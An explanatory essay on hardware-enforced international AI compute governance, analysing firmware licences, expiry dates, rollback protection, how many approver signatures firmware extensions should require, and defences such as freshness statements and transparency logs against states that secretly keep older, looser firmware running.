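An owner can ignore a firmware update, but a chip that needs operating licences stops working without them. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence state the oldest firmware version that may run. The guarantee processor would block the AI chip if it had gone too long without a licence or if its firmware was older than the licence required. From day 60, the regulator would issue only licences that require version 8 or later. A chip on version 7 would keep working until its current licence ran out, and then its owner would have to install version 8 to use the next one.

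Petrie would number the licences to prevent reuse, and a chip would accept one only if its number was higher than any it had used before. If each licence also named a minimum firmware version, the numbering would help prevent a return to older firmware. Suppose a chip has used licence 13, which requires version 8 or later. The chip would then reject any unused licences numbered 10 to 12, even if they would have allowed version 7.

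Shorter licences move chips to new firmware sooner, but the regulator has to issue more of them. If licences last three months, a chip whose licence was renewed on day 59 can keep running version 7 until day 149, unless that version also has an expiry date. With renewals spread evenly over the 100,000 chips, the average delay would be 45 days, or 4.5 million chip-days under the old rules. Weekly licences would cut the average to three and a half days, but because each licence names a single chip, the regulator would have to issue 5.2 million a year instead of about 400,000.

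Software could easily generate and deliver most of these licences. Isolated sites would be harder to supply, because their computers have no outside connection for security reasons and someone would have to carry the files in. Petrie and Aarne suggest data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Licences could then arrive every day without any data leaving by the same route.

Short licences also use up memory. The chip has to record used licences somewhere the owner can't reset, and Petrie suggests spare fuses for this. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and about 25 years with three-month ones. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggests a new exchange with the regulator each time the chip starts. The chip generates a request containing a nonce, and the regulator signs it and sends it back, so the chip doesn't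 need a record of past licences. The exchange requires sending a message out of the site, so it can't work over a one-way link into the site.

Stockpiling licences would postpone the effect of a new minimum version. An owner with twelve unused weekly licences for version 7 on day 60 could use them one after another to keep running that version until day 144. To limit this, the regulator could issue only one or two licences at a time. Alternatively, it could give each licence a date after which the chip won't accept it, but the chip would then need a trustworthy clock.

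An owner can save an allowance of clock cycles in a similar way, because it measures how much the chip has worked, not how much time has passed. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, 90 days of continuous use comes to about 1.3 × 10^16 cycles. If an owner receives that allowance on day 0 and doesn't use the chip until day 60, the allowance will last until day 150. Petrie and Aarne note this risk and suggest that usage reports might reduce it. In Petrie's simplest design, a chip loses the rest of a partly used licence when it powers off, so an owner would have to save whole licences. Either way, the owner gives up two months of the chip's work, which makes sense only for someone who expects a stricter rule and badly wants to get around it.

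### Expiry dates and the onboard clock

A firmware expiry date works without any further messages to the chip after installation. For example, if the chip has an onboard clock, version 7 stops running on day 90 even if its owner hasn't heard of version 8. An isolated site needs one file for each version, whereas a licensing scheme might require a file for every chip every week.

This also makes rollback protection less important after the expiry date. If an owner reinstalls version 7 on day 95, the clock shows that it has expired and the chip locks. The fuses matter mainly between days 60 and 90, when the chip could still run either version, and as a second barrier if someone tampers with the clock. A manufacturer short of fuses could therefore leave some expired versions above the minimum, but then only the clock would stop them from running.

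The clock is the obvious target, since an owner who can set it back a month gets another month of version 7. Even without tampering, the designers have to decide what happens if the clock loses power while a chip is in storage. If it resumes from the last recorded time, an owner can postpone expiry by unplugging the chip, much like saving up cycles. If the chip locks until it receives a signed message with the correct time, expiry depends on messages after all, and a flat battery could disable an honest owner's chip. Petrie and Aarne include accurate timekeeping among flexHEG's requirements, but on current AI chips the clock would have only the physical protection the manufacturer has provided.

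Petrie, writing about meters that count clock cycles, suggests comparing several readings and penalising the owner if they disagree, for example by cancelling the rest of the chip's allowance. The same method could work for dates. This would make an attack harder because the attacker would have to alter all the clocks together, but it would also penalise an owner whose chip had an accidental fault.

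A sensible design would check the expiry date both at start-up and during use. Permanent start-up code could do the first check, but it runs only when the chip starts, and an owner could leave a chip running for months. Version 7's own code could check during use, but a bug in that code could let version 7 run past day 90, and a fix in version 8 wouldn't help a chip that hadn't installed it. Petrie warns that attackers may find ways to use a chip without triggering its usage checks, and recommends tying those checks to operations that happen often and are hard to disable.

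A fixed date is also slow in an emergency. If researchers discover on day 61 that version 7 allows something dangerous, it still won't expire until day 90. If a chip also needs weekly licences, the regulator could act sooner by refusing to issue any more for version 7.

### The advantage of updating last

Between days 60 and 90, the rules give owners a reason to wait. Suppose A's companies own 40,000 of the 100,000 chips, B's own 40,000 and C's own 20,000. Version 7 caps any one training run at 10^26 operations, and version 8 lowers the cap to 10^25. On day 60, A and B install version 8 on all their chips and raise the minimum version. C says it will follow soon but waits until day 90.

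If each of C's chips performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated speed, 20,000 of them can complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, which is twice the new cap. A and B can't respond with a similar run because their chips will no longer start version 7. Rollback protection keeps A and B from cheating, but it also puts them at a disadvantage because they updated promptly.

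Aarne and Petrie identify this problem but don't solve it. Without rollback protection, A and B could return to version 7 as soon as they noticed C's delay, so C would gain less by waiting. But any of the three could also return to it secretly. The parties to an agreement have to choose between these risks or find a way to make everyone update at the same time.

Version 8 could include a start date. Chips could install it from day 60 but would keep the old cap until day 90, when they would all switch to the lower one. Owners would lose nothing by installing early. However, the stricter rule would not take effect until day 90 even for owners willing to follow it at once, which is a problem if the rule responds to an urgent danger.

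The states could also update in small batches. Petrie and colleagues suggest something similar for voluntary commitments, with each party taking turns to bind some of its devices. Each state might update a tenth of its chips every three days and attest to the result before anyone started the next batch. If C stopped after its third batch, A and B might already have completed their fourth, but they could then stop too, leaving C with an advantage over a tenth of their chips instead of all of them.

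Licences would shorten the wait if C couldn't issue them to itself. If C's chips needed a new licence every week, signed by both A and B, then A and B could require version 8 from day 60. C's last chip on version 7 would stop by day 67, unless C had saved some licences.

### Lockdown or a baseline ruleset

On day 90, any chip still on version 7 either locks completely or falls back to a baseline ruleset. Locking is technically simpler, because nobody has to decide in advance which uses are harmless, and no old rules remain in force. But it treats a hospital that uses its chips to read scans the same as a laboratory trying to avoid the new cap.

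A baseline ruleset would let some of that work continue. Petrie and colleagues sketch two kinds of permission. The first allows any computation on a small enough group of chips, on the grounds that anyone who wanted to misuse that much computing power could find it elsewhere. The chips would have to confirm that their outside connection was too slow for them to work as part of a larger cluster. The second allows particular jobs at a larger scale, such as running a specific AI model with specific safeguards, once the authorities have signed them as safe. Those approvals would be permanent, which is risky because people may discover a model's dangers only long after its release. A state that could sign its own jobs as safe could use that power to escape the international rules.

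Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee owners some use of their chips whatever the approvers decided later. It might also make states more willing to accept new rules by majority vote, since a state that lost the vote could fall back to the baseline. But they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely, even with that guarantee.

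The limits would also be hard to set. Petrie and Aarne's technical volume describes a simpler version of the idea that slows the chip without stopping it. If the permanent allowance is too generous, owners can ignore new rules and still do most of what they want, but a very small allowance offers them little more than lockdown would.

The most serious objection is that the approvers can't reliably repair a permanent fallback. Suppose this baseline permits groups of up to 64 chips, and somebody finds a way to make 20,000 chips look like separate groups of 64 while they work together. The approvers can put a correction into version 9, and owners who need version 9 for other work will install it. But an owner who wants to exploit the flaw will let the current version expire and stay on the baseline. The threat of falling back to the baseline usually compels owners to update, but it won't work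 on this owner. New chips could leave the factory with a corrected baseline, but old ones would keep the flaw for as long as they worked. Their owners could then avoid every later rule by letting the firmware expire.

Full lockdown leaves much less permanent code that could contain bugs, although the mechanism that stops the chip could still have one. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be very hard to build into early flexHEG devices and might have to come later. They argue that if the baseline eventually allowed most uses other than research and development, the agreement might not need lifetime extensions, because missing an expiry date would be far less disruptive. Until then, chips would lock at expiry, and the approvers would need a way to keep an old version running when they couldn't agree on a new one.

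## How a version's lifetime is extended, and how extensions can be abused

Aarne and Petrie propose allowing extensions because, without them, all 100,000 chips would lock on day 90 if talks about version 8 failed, and an approver could use the threat of a shutdown to extract concessions.

An approver can demand more in return for its signature when refusing to sign would do it less harm. C's companies own 20,000 of the chips, and A's and B's own the other 80,000. If C threatens to withhold its signature from version 8, A and B may doubt the threat, because carrying it out would shut down C's own AI industry too. The threat is much easier to believe if C has secretly freed its own chips from the enforcement, because only A and B would then lose the use of their chips.

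If A and B can extend version 7 by themselves, C can no longer shut down their chips, but it may still be ahead. Suppose C's method of evading the restrictions relies on a bug in version 7. Fixing the bug requires a new version, which C can veto. A and B would have to either run version 7, which restricts them but not C, or let their chips lock. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of falling so far behind could make many important states reject this kind of agreement. Extensions make falling behind less damaging, but they don't rule it out.

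An approver might also fail to sign because it has lost its key. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes that each chip contain thousands of small circuits that stop working without regular licences. He notes that an attacker who destroyed all the signing keys would permanently disable the chips, and recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, losing one approver's key would block every future update, including one to remove that key from the chips' list of signers. The chips could then keep running only on extensions signed by the other approvers.

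These schemes are still only proposals. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. One of them, closely related to these schemes, requires several parties to sign before a training run can start. Ansari rates it "speculative", the lowest category, reports finding no prototype, and lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the open questions.

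### A secret extension

In the simplest case that Aarne and Petrie consider, one approver's signature is enough to extend a version. The chips would then lock only if every approver refused to sign. But any approver could also keep an old version in use without the others' agreement, and Aarne and Petrie describe how an approver might exploit this.

On day 60, A, B and C sign version 8 after new evidence of a danger. The same week, A secretly signs an extension of version 7 to day 180. It keeps version 8 off all 10,000 chips in one data centre, because a chip that has raised its minimum version can't go back. Someone carries the extension into the building on a storage drive. On day 90, when version 7's original lifetime ends, each chip checks the extension, finds a genuine signature from an authorised approver, and keeps running under the old rules. A's other 30,000 chips install version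 8 and send valid attestations.

A hasn't forged a signature or opened a sealed enclosure. The 10,000 chips can't detect that version 8 exists unless their designers have added a way to do so. A still has to explain why those chips never send an attestation, and Aarne and Petrie suggest it might claim they were lost in transit.

Aarne and Petrie's most direct remedy is to require more signatures for an extension. They also suggest hardware that would stop an approver from signing both documents, but leave the details to further research.

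### What the approvers sign

For version 8, Petrie and Aarne's signature-checking program would require valid signatures from three different approvers. Suppose the file arrives with five signatures, from A, B, B, D and C in that order. The program counts A's signature and B's first one. It skips B's second signature because it is a repeat, and D's because D isn't an authorised signer. C's signature brings the count to three, and the program accepts the update.

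Each signature covers only the hash of the firmware file. This is enough for an update, because Aarne and Petrie put the lifetime inside the update, so the hash protects both the lifetime and the rules. An extension doesn't change the firmware file, so there is no new hash to sign. If chips used the same program for extensions, with two signatures required, an owner could keep extending version 7 forever by reusing the signatures that A, B and C gave it when they first approved it.

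The approvers could instead release version 7 again with a later expiry date in the file. That would change the hash, so they would have to sign again. But the program can't distinguish a file with a new date from one with new rules, so it would have to require all three signatures in either case. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could require different numbers of signatures, with a smaller majority for changing a parameter file within a set range of values. The expiry date could go in such a file.

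Another option is a separate short message, which the approvers sign instead of the firmware. Aarne and Petrie don't specify its format, but it would need at least:

- a label marking it as an extension, so that nobody can reuse a signature made for another purpose
- the version number and hash of the firmware it extends
- the new expiry date, as a calendar date, because an owner could apply a message granting "90 more days" again and again
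- a serial number, so that a chip can reject an older message after receiving a newer one
- the chips it covers, which might be all of them or a list of identities

The chip would hash the whole message and count the valid signatures on that hash. Several of these fields already exist in ordinary firmware updates. The IETF's *RFC 9124*, a 2022 document on updates for small internet-connected devices, describes a manifest that accompanies the firmware and includes a sequence number that only rises, so an attacker can't return a device to an older release. It also lists separate fields for the class of device, the required earlier version and an expiration time.

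A serial number is less useful against the chip's owner. Suppose the approvers sign extension number 4, which expires on day 180, then change their minds and sign number 5, which expires on day 120, to shorten it. A chip that has received number 5 will reject number 4, but an owner who wants the extra 60 days won't deliver number 5 to the chip.

Extensions are also much easier to copy than the licences in Petrie's off-switch design. In that design, each circuit generates a random 128-bit number and accepts only a licence made for that number, so a copied licence is useless and the issuer has to answer a request for every renewal. An extension that covers all chips is a single file that works on any of them. This makes it easy to supply isolated sites, but the signers can't tell how many chips are using it. Listing the covered chips in the extension would help, and would also make a secret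 extension more incriminating if it leaked, because the file would identify the hidden chips.

### How many signatures an extension should need

Aarne and Petrie discuss qualitatively how many signatures an extension should require. If too few are required, a small group can extend a version secretly. Requiring too many lets a small group hold everyone's chips hostage by refusing to sign. The following arithmetic, which is not from Aarne and Petrie, makes these limits exact.

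Let n be the number of approvers, u the number of signatures an update needs, and e the number an extension needs. An update and a conflicting extension together carry at least u + e signatures. If u + e is more than n, at least u + e − n approvers must have signed both.

Computer scientists use the same count to keep groups of machines consistent. In Paxos, a widely used method for getting computers to agree on a value, each decision takes two rounds of voting. *Flexible Paxos* (Howard, Malkhi and Spiegelman, 2016) showed that two groups of voters need to overlap only if they come from different rounds. *Legible Consensus* (2026) gives the condition as q1 + q2 > N, where q1 and q2 are the numbers of votes needed in the two rounds and N is the number of machines. One round can therefore need few votes if the other needs many. An overlap of one is enough for machines that may crash but don't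 send false messages. Approvers might lie, so their overlap has to be larger than the number likely to cheat.

Suppose the agreement should withstand f cheats, who are willing to sign both documents, and b refusers, who won't sign any extension.

- The cheats can't produce a secret extension without help if u + e − n is at least f + 1. This means that e must be at least n + f − u + 1.
- An extension fails if n − e + 1 approvers refuse to sign it. For the chips to survive b refusals, e must be at most n − b.

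Both conditions can hold only if n + f − u + 1 is no greater than n − b, which simplifies to u ≥ f + b + 1. So if an update needs only a few signatures, no signature requirement for extensions can protect the agreement well against both dangers.

| Approvers (n) | Signatures for an update (u) | Signatures for an extension (e) | Fewest double signers for a conflicting pair | Refusals that block an extension | Cheats withstood (f) | Refusers withstood (b) |
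|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

With three approvers, requiring two signatures for an extension is the only rule that gives any protection against both secret extensions and refusals to extend. It protects against one approver acting alone, but not against two acting together. A and B could secretly extend version 7 for themselves. They could also refuse to extend it unless C met their demands, which Aarne and Petrie give as a weakness of majority rules in small groups. Carrying out that threat would lock A's and B's own chips too, so the threat would be most convincing if both had already freed their chips.

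Five approvers work better if updates still need everyone's signature, because it then takes three of them to cheat or to block. But any of the five states can then veto a new rule, and Aarne and Petrie also expect a larger group to agree more slowly.

Lowering the requirement for updates to four of five approvers stops a single state from vetoing a new rule or a bug fix. If one approver has freed its own chips, the other four can still repair the flaw. But a secret extension now needs only two approvers, instead of three, to sign both the new version and an extension of the old one. Suppose E voted against version 8 and the other four signed it. E can sign an extension of version 7 without contradicting itself, so only two of the others need to sign it too.

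The same numbers apply to stolen and lost keys. A stolen key has the same effect as one more approver who might cheat, because the thief can sign as its owner. A lost or destroyed key has the same effect as one more approver who refuses to sign. If one signature were enough to extend a version, a thief with one stolen key could extend it on any number of chips.

### Why a threshold doesn't expose the colluders

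Requiring more signatures means that a cheat has to find more partners, but it doesn't expose the cheating if the cheat finds them. With a threshold of two, A and B can secretly sign the extension and deliver it only to their own data centres. C sees the three signatures on version 8 and has no reason to suspect that the extension exists.

The signatures become strong evidence once somebody obtains both documents. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) studied how to identify the culprits after a group of computers has produced two conflicting decisions. The methods they examined can withstand up to t dishonest machines out of 3t + 1, so they asked what happens when more than t cheat. In one version of a classic method, every message carried a digital signature, and one honest machine's records were enough to prove the guilt of at least t + 1 others, as long as no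 more than 2t had cheated. Another version was equally safe in normal use, but some of its messages carried only authentication codes, which don't prove to outsiders who sent a message. With that version, even the records of all the honest machines together couldn't prove anyone's guilt.

The signature format also affects whether a leaked extension can be traced to its signers. Petrie and Aarne's program uses separate signatures with names attached, so a leaked extension would show who had signed it. Designers might prefer a threshold signature, which combines all the signatures into one. According to *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023), some kinds reveal every signer, while others hide both the signers and the number required. With a private kind, C might find the extension and still be unable to prove which of its partners had betrayed it.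 The paper also describes a compromise in which the holder of a secret tracing key can identify the signers but the public can't. The approvers would then have to decide whom to trust with the key.

An innocent approver would also have trouble proving its innocence. Petrie and Aarne point out that although a signature proves that someone signed, proving that they didn't would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the private key. If 10,000 of A's chips really were lost at sea, A couldn't show that it had never signed an extension for them.

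### What 90 extra days are worth

A secret extension that moves 10,000 chips from day 90 to day 180 gives them 900,000 chip-days under the old rules. Using the same assumed speed as before, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip:

- 10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 21.6 million chip-hours
- 21.6 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 operations a second = about 3 × 10^25 operations

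The total is proportional to the assumed speed, so a newer chip that was twice as fast would double it. The assumed speed is about a fifth of the H100's peak, which Petrie and Aarne give as 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second for 8-bit whole numbers.

The hidden data centre could therefore train a model with three times the computation that version 8's cap of 10^25 operations allows, while staying well under version 7's cap of 10^26. The chips would pass version 8's cap after 29 days. If A had started the run on day 60, while version 7 was still in force everywhere, it would reach about 4 × 10^25 operations by day 180. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations.

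Whether this would tempt a state depends on what it hopes to gain. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, winning an AI race is worth more, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. Cheating pays if

(value of winning) × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × (cheat's chance of winning) > 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of catastrophe, a state should cheat only if cheating would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. One secret training run seems unlikely to do that against an equal rival. But if winning is worth 2, the required chance falls to 56%, and a modest head start might be enough. The authors warn that their conclusions are sensitive to this value. The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than a global catastrophe, and the authors acknowledge that a more realistic assumption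 could make cheating more tempting.

Rules that prevent cheating may also slow the victims' response to it. Aarne and Petrie argue that a cheat can build a longer lead under enforced rules than under an agreement that relies on verification, because under verification the others can abandon the limits as soon as they discover the violation. Suppose C finds A and B's hidden data centre on day 120. C's chips have installed version 8 and can't return to version 7, and C can't authorise looser firmware without A's and B's signatures. C has to respond by other means, such as sanctions, while the run continues.

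### Honest extensions and repeated renewals

An extension can undermine a newer version even if nobody meant it to. Suppose the talks about version 8 look hopeless on day 50, and A and B openly extend version 7 to day 180 so that hospitals and businesses can plan ahead. On day 60, the talks succeed. The extension is still valid because A and B can't withdraw their signatures, so any chip that hasn't installed version 8 can stay on version 7 until day 180.

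If every owner did this, they would gain nine million chip-days in total, ten times as many as in the secret case. The secret extension is more dangerous in one respect, because only the cheats benefit from it. When the extension is public, everyone has the same opportunity, but the stricter rule could still take effect three months late. The arithmetic counts both A and B as double signers, so an investigator would need to know when they signed the extension and whether they had announced it.

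Waiting until day 85 to sign an extension would reduce this risk, since the approvers would be much surer by then that the talks had failed. But if A refused to sign, the others would have only five days to respond, and someone would still have to carry the file to isolated sites. For a similar problem with states' voluntary commitments about their chips, Petrie and colleagues suggest that states promise to renew each commitment some time before it ends, so that the others have warning if one fails to renew. The approvers could likewise set day 75 as the deadline for signing an extension, and keep the extension short. An extension to day 120 would cover a month of further talks, and if the talks succeeded, the old rules could remain in use for at most 30 days after day 90.

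Repeated renewals raise a different problem. If A and B prefer version 7, they can veto every stricter proposal and sign another extension each time version 7 is about to expire. C can object but can't stop them, because an extension needs only two signatures. No approver has signed two conflicting documents, because there is never a version 8. If version 7 couldn't be extended, failing to agree would lock everybody's chips, so all three would have a reason to compromise, but extensions let A and B keep the current rules by refusing to agree.

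Repeated renewals also delay bug fixes. Three 90-day extensions would extend the one-month lifetime suggested for the first versions to ten months. If the dispute is only about the rules, the approvers could sign a release that fixes the bugs and keeps the old limits. That wouldn't work if one of them was secretly using a bug, because that approver would have a reason to veto the fix.

### Limits on length and number

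An agreement could limit how long an extension lasts and how often the approvers can renew it. Limiting the length reduces what a cheat gains from each secret signature. At the assumed speed, 10,000 chips can perform 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, 1 × 10^25 in 30 days and 5 × 10^24 in 14 days. If the extension lasted 14 days, the hidden data centre could not exceed the new cap with a run started on day 90, but it could still finish a larger run that it had started earlier.

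Without a limit on the number of extensions, A could sign another secret one every fortnight. A chip could count the extensions it had accepted, but it would need storage that its owner couldn't reset. It would be simpler to write a final date into version 7, such as day 150, and have the chip reject any extension past that date. The hash of version 7 would cover the final date, so a small group couldn't change it. If all the approvers wanted to keep the old rules for longer, they could sign a new release with a later date.

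The limit on extensions has to be in version 7 from the start. If the approvers discover the danger of long extensions only on day 60 and add strict limits to version 8, a chip that stays on version 7 will still apply version 7's limits.

A final date also brings back the problem that extensions were meant to solve. If no extension can go beyond day 150, a state that wants concessions only has to refuse version 8 until then. The others gain 60 days to negotiate, find other computing power or put pressure on the refuser before their chips lock. A later date would give more time both to them and to a cheat.

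Longer extensions could also require more signatures. Any one approver might be able to grant 14 days once, while anything longer would need two signatures, and going past the final date would need all three. No single refusal could then cause a sudden shutdown, and a party cheating alone would gain only 14 days. A could still try to use all 40,000 of its chips during those 14 days, which would give it about 2 × 10^25 operations, but it would have to explain why none of them was reporting version 8.

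### The case for letting approvers block

Aarne and Petrie also set out the view that every major party should be able to stop the chips by refusing an extension, although this section has so far treated such refusals as a danger. If advanced AI could threaten everyone's survival, each party arguably has a right to stop its further development. A state that could block extensions could also use that power to demand stronger safety measures or a fairer share of AI's benefits.

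*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) takes a similar position on operating licences. It proposes letting the main stakeholders approve or deny further computing according to the current level of risk, and calls the result a "controllable pause button". On this view, an extension should need every approver's signature, as in the third row of the table. A secret extension would then require all three approvers to collude, and any one of them could let version 7 expire if they thought the risks had become too great.

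Ansari warns that many states would find it unacceptable for a single authority to be able to disable their chips remotely. Requiring every approver to sign an extension avoids creating a single authority, but any one approver can then disable everyone's chips by not signing. This veto gives the most power to a state that has secretly freed its own chips. Supporters of the veto would need to be very confident that nobody could defeat the enforcement, and the flexHEG proposal doesn't claim that early devices would be that secure.

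The approvers might reduce the damage by treating research chips and deployment chips differently. Aarne and Petrie think the veto would be more workable if it applied only to chips used for research and development, while chips that run finished models, especially in critical systems, had a baseline ruleset to fall back on. An extension for research chips could then require all three signatures without putting hospitals at risk. But the hardware would have to prevent large training runs on the deployment chips. Otherwise a state could buy 10,000 chips for deployment and use them for research while its rivals' research chips were locked.

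## Can a chip tell that a newer version has been agreed?

A and B's secret extension works because the chips in their hidden data centre keep accepting it after version 8 exists. If those chips could detect version 8, they could reject the extension. But the owner decides which files reach a chip, and checking those files alone cannot show whether the approvers have since agreed on a newer version.

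In a deadlock, the talks have failed by day 90, version 8 doesn't exist, and A and B extend version 7 so that the chips don't lock. In a double-cross, all three approvers signed version 8 on day 60, but A and B still sign the same extension. In both cases, the owner gives the chip identical files, version 7 and the extension. The chip's stored keys, minimum version and clock reading are also the same. The check is a calculation on these inputs, so it gives the same result. A chip that accepts the extension in a deadlock, as it should, will therefore also accept it in a double-cross. If the calculation uses a random number, the probability of acceptance is the same in both cases.

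Better cryptography doesn't help, because the signatures are genuine in both cases. Requiring more signatures makes a double-cross harder, but the chip still receives the same data if enough approvers collude. Rollback protection doesn't help either, because these chips never receive version 8.

The chip needs information that depends on whether a newer version has been agreed, and that the owner can't forge or gain by withholding. It therefore has to require confirmation that no newer version exists, and stop if none arrives, because the owner wouldn't deliver a warning that version 8 exists. Operating licences rely on the same principle.

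### Freeze attacks on ordinary software

Designers of software update systems have dealt with a milder form of this problem for years. The Update Framework, a specification begun in late 2009 for securing such systems, calls it an indefinite freeze attack. An attacker positioned between a computer and its update server keeps sending the same outdated list of releases. Every signature on the list is genuine, so the computer treats its software as current, and the attacker can exploit a security flaw that a newer release has fixed.

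The framework addresses this with a small timestamp file that identifies the current list of releases. An automated process re-signs the file frequently, each time with a new expiry date. When a computer looks for updates, it compares the expiry date with the current time. If the file has expired, the computer stops and reports a possible freeze attack. The Linux distribution Debian also limits how long its signed list of packages is valid, in its case to two weeks, according to *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (Hof and Carle, 2017).

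An attacker can still block updates under this scheme. The Update Framework guarantees only that the computer will detect the problem, and whoever builds the update system decides how it responds. Detection is usually enough, because the computer's owner wants the update and will investigate. An owner who is keeping version 8 from its chips would ignore the warning, so an AI chip would have to lock automatically.

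The framework also keeps the key for the timestamp file on a connected server, because the file needs signing so often. It treats the risk to users as minimal if somebody steals the key, since a thief can't install malicious software with that key alone. Under an AI agreement, however, a thief could use it to certify version 7 as the latest version indefinitely, which would be enough for an owner who wants to keep the old rules.

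RFC 9124, the IETF document on updates for small devices, is closer to the case of an AI chip because it covers attacks by the device's own user. In one attack, a device has been offline for a long time, and the attacker offers it a release that is newer than its installed firmware but older than the latest one. The device accepts the release as current. If the attacker is an outsider on the network, the device can show its user the expiry date and ask for confirmation. If the user is the attacker, RFC 9124 suggests an online check, for example with a trusted timestamp server. It warns that a flawed time source lets an old update pass as new, but physical attacks are outside its scope, so it doesn't cover an owner who opens the device and slows its clock.

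### A recent statement of the latest version

For an AI chip, the equivalent of the timestamp file would be a signed statement such as "on day 88, the latest agreed version was 7". The firmware would accept an extension only with a recent statement that names the same version. In a deadlock, honest signers would keep issuing statements that name version 7, and the chips would keep running. In a double-cross, every honest statement after day 60 would name version 8. The chip would refuse the extension whether the owner delivered one of those statements or none. Petrie and Aarne want flexHEG to be able to make some updates depend on conditions other than signatures, and a recent statement could be one of them.

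A chip needs to check for a newer version repeatedly while it relies on an extension, not just when it accepts one. Suppose A and B openly extend version 7 on day 50, ten days before version 8 exists. A chip that checks only on that day will correctly find that version 7 is the latest, and it could then run until day 180. If the chip instead needs a new statement every week, the extension stops working soon after version 8 replaces the old rules. Repeated checks would also deal with honest extensions that outlive their purpose. Like a limit on extensions, this requirement has to be in version 7 from its release.

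It is less obvious who should sign the statements. A and B could sign a false one as easily as they signed the extension, so their signatures would add nothing. If C also had to sign, A and B couldn't get a false statement accepted by themselves, but C could lock everybody's chips by refusing, which extensions exist to prevent. Requiring a set number of approvers to sign the statement amounts to a higher threshold for extensions. The statements are more useful if they come from organisations that have no say over the rules and only certify what a public record contains.

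### Live queries and dated statements

The chip can itself request the statement through a live query, much as in the start-up exchange that Petrie suggests for licences. The chip sends a nonce to a server, which signs a reply containing the nonce and the number of the latest version. The chip doesn't need the date, since a reply with the right nonce must have been signed after the chip sent the nonce.

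The chip still needs something to prompt its next query. A clock could do this, but a cycle counter like the one in Petrie's offline licensing would be harder to cheat, because an owner can't keep the chip computing without using up cycles. The main drawback of queries is that every chip needs its own reply, as with licences, and a way to send messages out, which a military laboratory might not allow.

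A chip can check a dated statement without sending the signers a request. The signers publish the statement as one short file each day, and the same file works on every chip, so they publish 365 files a year however many chips there are. Someone can carry the file into an isolated building or send it in through a data diode. The chip compares the date with its own clock and rejects any statement older than a fixed limit, such as seven days.

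*CHAINIAC* (Nikitin, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues, 2017) is a prototype software-update system that works in a similar way. A group of servers jointly signs a record of the current time and the hash of the latest release. They sign a new record whenever a release appears, and every hour if none does. Before signing, each server checks that the hash is correct and that the time is close to its own, for example within five minutes. If a user's computer stops receiving new records and its clock is roughly right, the user can conclude that someone may be withholding updates. Nikitin and colleagues treat protecting that clock as an important but separate problem.

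If the owner is the attacker, the two problems are hard to separate. A chip whose clock is 30 days slow will accept a statement that is 37 days old instead of seven. If the owner stops the clock at day 59, the statement from day 59 will never become too old. A newer statement could correct the clock, because the true date can't be earlier than the date on a genuine statement, but the owner would withhold it. The cycle counter offers some protection here too. A chip can't perform a month's worth of cycles in one day, so if its clock shows only one day passing over that many cycles, the clock is wrong and the chip can lock.

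### How a transparency log works

A server that signs statements could also send most chips a statement naming version 8 and send A's chips one naming version 7, and nobody else would see the difference. A transparency log makes this harder by putting every update and extension in a public record that the operator can add to but not alter. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which Hof and Carle describe as a public view of all the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. Website operators can check it for certificates wrongly issued in their name.

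Under the basic rule, an AI chip would accept an update or extension only with proof that the log contains it. Version 8 couldn't take effect until it was in the log, and A and B couldn't use their extension without publishing it.

The log stores its entries in a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree. With eight entries, the operator first computes a hash of each one, h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes the result, so that h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), and repeats this until a single hash is left:

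- the first level gives h12, h34, h56 and h78
- the second level gives h1234 and h5678
- the root is H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. To append an entry, it adds the entry's hash at the end, recomputes the tree and signs the new root. Changing an old entry would change the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 7, the operator supplies h8, h56 and h1234. The chip hashes entry 7 to get h7, combines h7 with h8 to get h78, combines h56 with h78 to get h5678, and combines h1234 with h5678 to get a root. If this root matches the signed one, entry 7 is in the log. The proof needs three hashes for eight entries and only 20 for a million.

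A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without changing earlier ones. If the chip stored the root when the log had four entries, it already has h1234. The operator supplies h5678, and the chip checks that H(h1234 ‖ h5678) equals the new root. In Hof and Carle's system for Debian's package manager, each computer keeps the signed root of the largest tree it has seen and compares later roots with it. An AI chip would have to keep that root somewhere its owner couldn't reset.

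These proofs show what a log contains, but the chip needs to establish that the log contains no version later than 7. It can do this because the number of entries is signed. The approvers would sign updates and extensions so rarely that the log might have only a few dozen entries, and a chip could download them all, recompute the root and look through them. In a longer log, every entry could include the number of the latest agreed version. The chip would then check only the last entry, and anyone who read the log could confirm that the version number was right.

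A log doesn't prevent a freeze attack by itself. The root from day 59 is genuine, includes version 7, and passes every inclusion and consistency check, so an owner could keep presenting it to a chip for years. The chip therefore also has to limit the age of the roots it accepts, using either the root's date or a nonce.

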